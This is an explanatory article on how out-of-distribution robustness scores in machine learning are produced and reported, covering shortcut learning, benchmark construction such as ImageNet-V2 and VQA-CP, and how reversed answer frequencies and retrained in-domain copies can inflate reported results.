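# Reporting practices in out-of-distribution robustness evaluation

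## What does an out-of-distribution robustness score tell us?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness evaluation measures how well a machine learning model performs on data that differ in some chosen way from its training data. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of test examples the model gets right. Researchers run these evaluations because models in use often receive data unlike their training data, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife survey puts its cameras in a new forest. High accuracy on familiar data gives little assurance that a model will perform well in such cases. An OOD score can give some, but how much depends on how the researchers produced it, and papers do not always include those details.

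### Training, validation and test data

Supervised learning uses a collection of examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the word "cow". Researchers normally divide the collection at random into three parts. An algorithm fits the model to the training set by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop training. They set the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate accuracy on examples that played no part in the training or those decisions. Because the split is random, all three parts follow the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and labels with the same statistical links between them. Accuracy on fresh examples from the training distribution is called *in-domain accuracy*, though many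 papers write "in-distribution" or "ID" instead of "in-domain".

A random split guards well against memorization, because a model that has only stored its training pictures will fail on new ones, but it can't detect a wrong rule that works equally well on both sides of the split. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). A test set split off at random has the same layout, so all three rules pass it and the test score cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's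 accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

Position here is a *spurious feature*, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but does not predict it, or predicts its opposite, in the shifted data. The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. More scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed this, because they would carry the same tokens. The problem persisted in larger models at least until 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions where spurious correlations mislead such models, and the best model scored 37.9%.

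### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and test distributions, and *OOD accuracy* is accuracy on test data from the shifted distribution. For an input x and label y, the joint distribution p(x, y) factors in two ways, as p(x)·p(y|x) and as p(y)·p(x|y). Much of the standard vocabulary describes which factor changes and which stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift in language technology, sets out this vocabulary in full.

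In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model that learned to name animals from daytime photographs might be given photographs taken at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a fox is still "fox".

In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same. The usual example is diagnosis from symptoms. During an influenza epidemic, a larger share of patients has influenza, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

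**The link between a feature and the label can change.** *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) illustrates this with photographs of celebrities. If most men in the training set have dark hair, a model may treat dark hair as a sign that the person is a man and then misclassify blond men. The test set has more blond men, but they look the same as those in the training set. This differs from concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes, as when two professional translators follow different conventions.

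**Changed proportions of subgroups.** The training data mix groups with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, and the test data mix the same groups with different weights β₁, β₂ and so on. At the extreme, the test set contains only one group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. On one of them, a model that identifies land use from satellite images had an accuracy of 55.3% on images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa.

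An average can almost completely hide a failure of this last kind. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the group sizes for Waterbirds, a popular dataset of birds against altered backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 belong to the most common combination of bird and background and 56 to the rarest. On data with those proportions, a model that misclassified every image in the rarest group would lose about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Papers on subgroups therefore usually also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

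The categories overlap. Yang and colleagues find three types of shift in a single dataset, Waterbirds. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats simple shifts as building blocks for more complicated ones. It reports that, across more than 85,000 trained models, the best methods differed from one dataset and shift to another. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images. An OOD score is therefore evidence about the shift in that test set, and any wider claim of robustness needs more than one such score.

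### Why one number is not enough

A benchmark's test images matter mainly as a proxy for an ability, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that a dataset is useful only as long as it remains a good proxy. OOD accuracy is meant to measure generalization, the ability to produce sensible outputs for data beyond the training set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a model must therefore also stay accurate on in-domain data. A model that gets better on unusual cases by getting worse on ordinary ones has not clearly learned to generalize.

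*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation that has two features, shape and colour. Shape determines the label, with some noise. Colour agrees with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the OOD test data, so a high p means a strong link in training that reverses at test time. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the training examples and relies more on colour as p grows. The first two rows below give approximate results from the simulation at p = 0.98, using accuracy on the training data as a stand-in for in-domain accuracy. The last two rows follow by arithmetic from how the data are set up.

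| Rule | In-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (shape and colour) | about 99% | about 14% |
| Shape only | about 85% | about 85% |
| Colour only | 98% | 2% |
| Colour only, answer reversed | 2% | 98% |

From the first row to the second, the model stops using a feature that was useful in the training distribution. Its accuracy rises by about 71 points on the shifted data and falls by about 14 on the familiar data. That trade may be worthwhile, but the OOD column alone does not show the loss. The column is even more misleading in the last row, where a rule that predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates has the highest OOD accuracy in the table, even though it ignores shape.

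How much the in-domain column matters depends on the data the model will meet in use. If that data is a mix of the two distributions, then on these figures ordinary training beats the shape-only rule as long as shifted examples make up less than about one in six. The reversed colour rule beats the shape-only rule only if shifted examples make up more than about 86%. Someone who knows that the shift will be that large would do better to collect new training data.

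Reversal also works on a real benchmark. Teney, Kafle and colleagues tried it on VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which answers that are common in training become rare at test time. Their method counted how often each answer occurred for each type of question in the training data, then guessed at random with those frequencies inverted, without using the image. On yes/no questions it scored 83.25% on the OOD test set, above every previously published method in their comparison, and 55.36% on examples held out from the training data. A standard trained model scored 42.98% and 79.45%, respectively. Readers could detect the trick only from the scores on the held-out examples.

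*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes two classes of object whose typical backgrounds swap between the training and test distributions. Relying on the background can then raise accuracy on either distribution, but not on both. Researchers disagree about how often real datasets behave like this.

### How researchers choose the model they report

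A training method does not produce one model. It produces a different one for every combination of settings, and somebody has to pick.

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that the researcher fixes and the training algorithm does not adjust, such as the size of each correction to the weights or the number of passes through the data (epochs). A *regularizer* is a penalty that the researcher adds to the training objective to discourage some behaviour. The algorithm then minimizes

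total loss = prediction loss + λ · penalty,

and the weight λ is itself a hyperparameter. With λ at zero the penalty does nothing, and with λ very large it can swamp the task. Many *debiasing methods*, training methods meant to stop a model from relying on spurious features, take this form. In visual question answering, for example, the penalty often comes from a second model that sees only the question, and it pushes the main model away from answers that one could guess without the picture.

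A *random seed* is the number used to start the computer's random number generator, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The seed can affect accuracy on OOD data, though it ought not to matter much. Teney, Oh and colleagues compared ten copies of a network for finding tumours in tissue slides, which differed in the seed used for their first training. The copies had similar in-domain accuracy but different accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

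*Model selection* is the choice among all these candidates by their score on validation data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) includes in this the choice of hyperparameters, network design variants, and checkpoint (a saved state of the model at one point in its training). In ordinary supervised learning, model selection is routine because the validation set resembles the test set. In OOD work, validation data split off from the training set don't resemble the test set and share the training set's spurious features, so selecting on them will tend to favour models that use those features. Selecting on validation data from the test distribution, known as *oracle selection*, would favour the right models, but it assumes access to data that the evaluation treats as unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a selection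 rule.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

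A fixed OOD test set is vulnerable to both forms. Selecting among noisy scores is enough to produce the weak form, even without bad intent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism "regressional" Goodhart and illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are not the best ones. Similarly, if twenty models are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, a paper that reports the highest score will on average overstate the true accuracy by nearly two points.

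The strong form comes from how the test set is constructed. An OOD benchmark simulates an unknown test distribution, but when a public benchmark stays the same for years, its distribution is known. Researchers can design a method around that distribution, or fit it unintentionally by keeping whichever variant scores best. In the simulation above, raising OOD accuracy from 85% to 98% lowers in-domain accuracy from 85% to 2%. An ordinary random-split test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, but it leaves less room for this kind of fitting because the settings that suit it are close to those that suit the training data.

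### Four facts about any pair of scores

A reader needs to know four things before comparing a paper's in-domain and OOD accuracies with those from other papers.

1. The training data. A debiasing method works against the biases of a particular training set, and on a more balanced one it may have little to do.
2. The test data, including which kind of shift separates them from the training data, and whether the printed figure is an average over all examples or the accuracy of the worst group.
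3. Whether one model gave both scores. In visual question answering the in-domain figure commonly came from a retrained copy, a second model made with the same method on different data.
4. How the researchers chose that model: by which score, on whose data, and from how many candidates.

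## How are the benchmarks built, and how can their construction be exploited?

To test a model out of distribution, researchers need examples that differ from the training data but still have reliable labels. They can corrupt existing images, withhold one kind of data from training, change the task, collect new data using an earlier dataset's procedure, or split an existing dataset in a new way. This choice determines which failures a test can reveal. It also leaves a pattern in the test data, and a method can score higher by fitting that pattern without becoming more robust to anything else.

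### Corrupting images

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. For each type, a model's total error over the five levels is divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The model's score is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7.

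The underlying photograph and its label stay the same, so any extra mistakes must come from the corruption. But the list of corruptions is public, so anyone can train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to declare it if they do, citing earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with other types. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the list also lacks occlusions, translations and rotations.

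Robustness to artificial damage may not carry over to natural shifts either. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models on both kinds of shift. After accounting for ordinary accuracy, models' robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with their robustness to a set of new, unaltered photographs. Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not produce it.

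### Holding out a domain

In a second design, researchers train a model on several kinds of data and test it on a kind it has not seen. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. Researchers train on three of these domains and test on the fourth, repeating the process so that each domain is used once for testing. This resembles the common situation in which a model is applied to data from a new source and nobody has specified in advance how that data will differ.

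The result depends heavily on which domain is left out of training. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), one network reached 96.29% on photographs, 84.60% on art, 78.81% on cartoons and 78.90% on sketches. The average, 84.64%, is close only to the art score. A low score also can't be traced to a single cause, because a sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture and background at once.

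The domains in PACS are image styles, and researchers know beforehand which ones will be held out, so they can pick a method to suit them. One paper's method repaints the training images in other styles, and its largest gain came on sketches. This is sensible for PACS, but the gain is weak evidence that the method would help when a hospital changes its scanner. WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, holds out domains such as hospitals and camera locations, which brings the test closer to real use. Even there, success on one new hospital is only one observation of how a method handles new hospitals.

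### Changing the rules or filtering the examples

A test can also keep the inputs and change the correct answers. Suppose a language model has to add 45 and 36 in base nine. The answer is 82, but in base ten it would be 81. A model that reproduces familiar sums will write 81, so the test separates recall of the common case from use of the stated rule. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar version may be more difficult or the model may have misread the instruction. The test also requires a model that accepts instructions, since an ordinary image classifier can't be told that the rule has changed. Once the altered rule is public, developers can train models on it, which makes base nine familiar too.

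Other builders choose examples that an existing model gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of labelled web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while among better models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar episode with Swag, a filtered language test of common sense. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Filtering can thus produce a test that is hard mainly for models of the same generation as the filter.

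### Repeating the original recipe: ImageNet-V2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set without any deliberate shift. They repeated the steps used to assemble ImageNet's validation images, so that a model that had really learned the task should score about the same on both sets. They collected photographs of a similar age from Flickr, the original source, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the images that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its *selection frequency*, and images with a high value tend to be easy to recognize. The researchers estimated the selection frequencies of the original images in the same way, then drew 10,000 new images with matching frequencies.

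Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The results also don't fit overfitting to the old validation images, which researchers had used to tune their models for a decade. If overfitting were the cause, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

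Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. They showed how much this could matter by building two more test sets from the same pool of candidates with different selection rules.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
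| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but the rule used to select them changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the difference between the most and least accurate convolutional networks newer than AlexNet in the study.

The first set was harder than the original, even though it was supposed to match it in selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to noise in the measured frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Most Flickr candidates have low true frequencies, so a candidate that scores 0.75 probably has a true frequency below that. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, so one with the same score is more likely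 to have a true frequency above 0.75. Matching on the noisy score therefore pairs easier old images with harder new ones.

Their analogy compares a pile of rigged coins that always land heads with a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads every time, and they will seem to match the rigged coins until they are flipped again.

The paper also gives a simple mathematical model. If n workers judge each image, the distribution of true selection frequencies in the new set is a mixture:

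n/(n + α + β) · (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · (Flickr's distribution),

where α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the Flickr pool. In the paper's illustration both equal 2. With ten workers, 4/14 of the mixture, or 29%, then comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With 40 workers the share drops to 9%, and it never reaches zero.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the first study. When they used these new measurements to reweight the new set to match the original, the accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6 points by one statistical method and 3.6 by another. Their main estimate is that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 ± 1.0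 points remain unexplained. They also found signs of the bias in the first study's data, where using five judgements per image instead of ten widened the gap from 12 points to 14.

The correction also weakens one of the original arguments. After it, each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so it is no longer clear that newer models improve more on the new set than on the old. The remaining 3.6-point gap could reflect some overfitting, a genuine distribution shift, or further bias, for example from differences between individual workers, which the analysis did not model.

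Both papers attribute most of the drop to harder images, and the reanalysis explains how those images got into the new set. The 11.7-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of what a model loses on fresh data from the same source. It still reveals a weakness in the models. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people scored about equally well on the two sets, so the new photographs are harder for the models but not for people.

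### Re-splitting a dataset: VQA-CP

VQA-CP's distribution shift comes entirely from how its builders divided existing images and questions, so its history is the clearest example of how a method can exploit a benchmark's construction.

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. Many answers are easy to guess without the picture, because people who write "Is there a…" usually ask about something that is there. To weaken such patterns, VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, but some patterns remain. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a rule that ignores the image and gives the most common training answer for the question's opening words still scores 64.42% on yes/no questions. The training and test questions in VQA v2 also follow the same distribution, so the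 patterns that remain in the training questions help on the test questions too.

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") to remove that help. They made one version from VQA v2 and another from its predecessor, each time pooling the training and validation questions and dividing them again:

1. They sorted questions into types by their first few words, such as "What color is the". There are 65 of these prefixes.
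2. Within each type, they grouped the questions by correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white".
3. They put each group as a whole into either the training set or the test set.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes the third step as random, with a check that most words in the test questions also occur in training. The original paper describes a greedy procedure. It puts one group into the test set, then puts into training the unassigned group that covers most of the test-set words still missing from training. It repeats this until the test set holds about a third of the data. The version made from VQA v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Excluding words like "is" and "the", 99% of the distinct words in its test questions also appear in training, so the test questions are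 unfamiliar mainly in their combination of prefix and answer.

The new split lowered the accuracy of every existing model that Agrawal and colleagues tried. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, scored 52.02% on the ordinary VQA v2 split and 24.96% on the new one. The overall accuracy of the rule that guesses from the prefix fell from 32.06% to 8.76%. These drops are good evidence that the models relied on prefixes. The benchmark doesn't measure other kinds of bias, such as objects that usually appear together, because its builders did not change the distribution of images.

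Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) note in their survey of multimodal benchmarks, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, that re-splits like VQA-CP address shortcuts but not leakage from training data gathered across the web. If a recent model has already seen the public questions and answers, it has learned from more than the training side of the split.

### Why the answers come out reversed

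Step 3 has a side effect. If "Is there a…" questions with the answer "yes" go into training, those with the answer "no" have to supply the test set. In practice the separation is imperfect, partly because the people who annotated the questions sometimes disagreed. The test frequencies end up roughly proportional to the inverse of the training frequencies:

P(answer | prefix, test) ∝ 1 / P(answer | prefix, training).

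If a hypothetical prefix has 90 "yes" answers and 10 "no" answers in training, the inverted weights are 1/90 and 1/10, which become 10% "yes" and 90% "no" after scaling. If the test set has those proportions, random guessing with the inverted weights will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Guessing "yes" and "no" with equal probability would be right 50% of the time.

The random guesser that Teney, Kafle and colleagues tried on VQA-CP uses this rule. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, they also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top-scoring answer at test time, so that it output the second-highest instead. On a yes/no question, that is nearly always the opposite answer. The table shows accuracy on the OOD test set. Learned-Mixin+H had the highest overall score among the published methods in their comparison.

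| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 10.44% |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% |
| Ordinary trained model | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% |
| Same model, top answer blocked | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 52.01% |

The best published scores were 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions, so the inverted guesses score higher on both. They fail on the remaining "other" questions because those have too many possible answers. Blocking the top answer halves the model's accuracy on these questions but raises its overall score by almost two points, so someone who read only the overall score would think the model had improved. Blocking the top answer and inverting the frequencies both sharply reduce in-domain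 accuracy.

According to the paper, a simple classifier can identify which of the three kinds of answer a question calls for in more than 99% of cases. A researcher could therefore easily combine the trick with a serious method, using a good model for "other" questions and inverted guesses for the rest, and report a high overall score.

### How debiasing methods use the same pattern

Many of the published methods in the comparison can end up doing something similar to inverted guessing, though none is described that way. They usually derive a penalty from a question-only model. Teney, Kafle and colleagues built a simpler version to show the effect. It pairs each training question with a random image and penalizes the model for the probability it gives to the question's correct answer. They reason that the wrong image contains no evidence for the correct answer, so any confidence the model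 has in that answer must come from the question's wording.

The probabilities have to sum to one, however, so pushing "yes" down pushes "no" up. A mild penalty may cancel the model's preference for the common answer, but a strong one can reverse it, and on VQA-CP the reversed preference is usually right. Raising the penalty's weight λ from 5 to 12 increased the model's score on yes/no questions from 75.06% to 83.89%, about the same as the inverted guesses. At λ = 12, its overall score of 55.37% was above every published result in the comparison. The method doesn't explicitly use inverse frequencies, so a researcher who tunes λ on the test set can find the reversal without realizing it.

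Other methods use the construction more directly. A model for this task should learn P(answer | question, image), but the paper argues that many methods for VQA-CP in effect learn P(answer | question, image, type, split), where "type" is the question's prefix and "split" is whether the example belongs to training or test. Some read the prefix explicitly, and one uses the same question-type annotations that the builders used to make the split. These methods would need substantial changes if the bias came from the images or another property of the questions.

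Some of the reported progress is probably real. On "other" questions, where reversal helps little, Learned-Mixin+H gains about 3 points over the ordinary model, and the random-image penalty with λ = 5 gains about 2 while losing little in-domain accuracy on those questions. On yes/no questions, the same two methods gain about 30 and 32 points. Most of the reported improvement therefore comes from yes/no questions, where the score is easiest to inflate.

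### Is a known bias a fair target?

The designers of these methods have a reasonable defence. Reliance on question wording is a documented fault of these models, and Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP to encourage work on it. A method that removes the fault serves that purpose, and engineers who know of a bias in their own data would want such a method. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, who proposed Learned-Mixin, made this aim clear in their paper's title, which refers to "known dataset biases".

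The defence covers methods that remove the bias but not methods that reverse it, because a model that answers "no" whenever "yes" was common in training still depends on the prefix. Agrawal and colleagues wanted models that recognize a black dog even if most training answers were "white", and such a model should do well whichever answer is common. VQA-CP alone cannot distinguish removal from reversal, because it has one shift in one direction and both raise the score. A known bias is a fair target if the researchers name it, limit their claims to it, and show that the method also works when the bias points the other way. A claim of general robustness needs tests on shifts that the method's designers did not know about.

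### Borrowing a dataset from elsewhere

Another group's dataset for the same task can serve as such a test. Its makers had no reason to reverse anything, so it has no simple rule to exploit. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajic and colleagues, 2023), which shares its first author with the VQA-CP paper, tested two pretrained models this way across several datasets. The models generalized poorly and tended to learn the benchmark rather than the skills the task needs. But the strict automatic scoring also repeatedly marked correct responses as wrong, so part of a drop between datasets can come from the scoring.

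A borrowed dataset may also contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for models that answer a question by picking out a span of text. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset for this task, by accuracy on each of five other datasets that earlier studies had used as OOD tests.

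They then ranked the same models by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question, or choosing the first name that appears in the text when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much each model's accuracy dropped on the second group. If an OOD dataset exposes shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. Kendall's τ measures this agreement, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

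The last column below comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model on each dataset and measured how much accuracy it lost on average when the shortcuts did not apply.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Loss after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
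| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

A τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. A τ of 0.09 means about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on two of the five OOD datasets was therefore much worse than in-domain accuracy at exposing shortcuts. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

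With ten models, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance, and the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA elsewhere. The shortcut scores also come from SQuAD questions, which may favour the in-domain ranking. These problems are less likely to explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.09.

The last column supports a partial explanation, that a shortcut can keep working on a supposedly unfamiliar test. Models trained on the other datasets used the same shortcuts, in two cases about five times as heavily as the model trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA is among the worst datasets to train on and the best at exposing shortcuts, so shared shortcuts can't fully explain the results. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting matters too, since SearchQA and NaturalQuestions contain unusual separators and reference marks, and a model's score may depend on how well it handles them. Using more datasets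 did not solve the problem either, since the ranking by average accuracy over all five reached a τ of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone.

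## Why does retraining before the in-domain test make a method look better?

A method that raises its VQA-CP score by reversing the training bias loses in-domain accuracy, so an in-domain score should reveal the reversal. Most VQA-CP papers report an in-domain score, but it comes from a second model trained on data where reversing the bias lowers accuracy very little.

### Two models in one row of results

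*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes the procedure that almost all VQA-CP papers followed up to 2020:

1. Researchers train a model with their method on VQA-CP's training set and test it on VQA-CP's test set. This gives the OOD accuracy.
2. They start again and use the same method to train another model on VQA v2, the more balanced dataset from which VQA-CP was cut.
3. They test this retrained copy on VQA v2's validation set and report the result as in-domain accuracy.

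The two figures then appear side by side under the method's name, as if they described one model that does well in both settings. But the VQA-CP model was tested only on shifted data, and the in-domain score comes from the retrained copy. Teney, Kafle and colleagues compare nine published methods. Seven have an overall score on VQA v2, and only two have an overall score on examples held out from VQA-CP's own training data.

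The substitution matters because a method can behave differently on the two training sets. A method that gets its OOD score by reversing VQA-CP's imbalance has much less imbalance to reverse in VQA v2, where paired images make "yes" and "no" about equally likely.

### A two-answer example

Suppose every question starts with the same words and has the answer "yes" or "no". In the training data 80% of the answers are "yes", and in the shifted test data 80% are "no". Consider two rules that don't use the image. One matches the training frequencies by outputting "yes" at random 80% of the time. The other inverts those frequencies and outputs "yes" 20% of the time.

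The ordinary rule's guess matches the answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time on in-domain data and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time on OOD data. Inverting the rule swaps these scores, so accuracy falls by 36 points in-domain and rises by 36 points OOD.

Retraining both rules on data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" makes them identical, because inverting a 50/50 split leaves it unchanged. Both then score 50%. A paper that took its OOD scores from the original rules and its in-domain scores from the retrained ones would show a 36-point OOD gain with no in-domain loss.

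Real data are seldom perfectly balanced, but the cost shrinks quickly even when some imbalance remains. If a share p of the training answers is "yes", the difference between the two rules' in-domain scores is

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

The quantity 2p − 1 is the gap between the shares of the two answers, so the penalty is proportional to the square of that gap. Going from an 80/20 split to 60/40 cuts the gap to a third and the penalty to a ninth.

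| Training answers (yes/no) | In-domain accuracy, training frequencies | In-domain accuracy, inverted frequencies | Cost of inverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 60/40 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | none |

A third rule ignores the training frequencies and guesses "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so it scores 50% on any mixture of the two answers. It removes the bias instead of reversing it, as the inverted rule does. The two are easy to tell apart on held-out 80/20 data, where this rule scores 50% and the inverted rule scores 32%. After retraining on balanced data, all three rules score 50%.

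### The same effect on real data

Teney, Kafle and colleagues measured in-domain accuracy in two ways. They tested each VQA-CP model on 8,000 examples held out from VQA-CP's training set, and they also followed the usual practice of retraining every method on VQA v2.

Their two random guessers are the real counterparts of the rules above. On the held-out yes/no questions, the ordinary guesser scored 70.10% and the inverted one 55.36%, a cost of 14.7 points. When both took their frequencies from VQA v2 instead, they scored 65.55% and 64.11%, and the cost fell to 1.4 points. (All four scores are above 50%, probably because the benchmark's scoring also gives credit for answers that only some of the annotators chose.)

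A trained model shows the same pattern. The researchers added their random-image penalty to an ordinary network and varied the penalty's weight, λ. In each row of the table, the OOD and held-out scores come from one model, and the score in the last column comes from a retrained copy of that model.

| Penalty weight λ | OOD accuracy (VQA-CP test) | Held-out in-domain accuracy (VQA-CP) | Accuracy of the retrained copy (VQA v2) |
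|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| 5 | 51.15% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
| 12 | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

At λ = 12 the model loses 10.5 points on held-out data, but its retrained copy loses only 2.7, so retraining hides about three quarters of the loss. At λ = 5 the losses are 5.5 points and 0.7. A reader who saw only the retrained score would conclude that the method gained 12 points in OOD accuracy with almost no loss on held-out data.

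The choice of column can also change which setting looks best. Raising λ from 5 to 12 adds 4.2 points of OOD accuracy but lowers accuracy on the held-out data by 5.0 points, so someone who cares equally about the two distributions should stay at 5. The retrained copy loses only 2.0 points, which would lead the same person to choose 12.

### How much of the difference is due to retraining

The two in-domain columns use different test questions as well as different models. Even the ordinary network scores 64.73% on one set and 59.93% on the other, so only changes within a column are comparable. The held-out questions also share the imbalance of VQA-CP's training set, so knowing the common answer to a prefix helps on them. Any method that gives up this knowledge will lose some accuracy there, as the equal-probability rule does in the example. Part of the 10.5-point loss therefore comes from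 dropping this shortcut, but the held-out score alone does not show how much.

The choice of epoch may also have widened the difference. Following a custom they call flawed, Teney, Kafle and colleagues reported each VQA-CP model at the epoch with the highest accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, and each retrained copy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on VQA v2's validation set. Only the retrained copies therefore had an epoch chosen for in-domain accuracy. The comparison also gives a single figure for each setting, with no spread over random seeds. Sampling error is less of a concern, at about one point either way with 8,000 questions.

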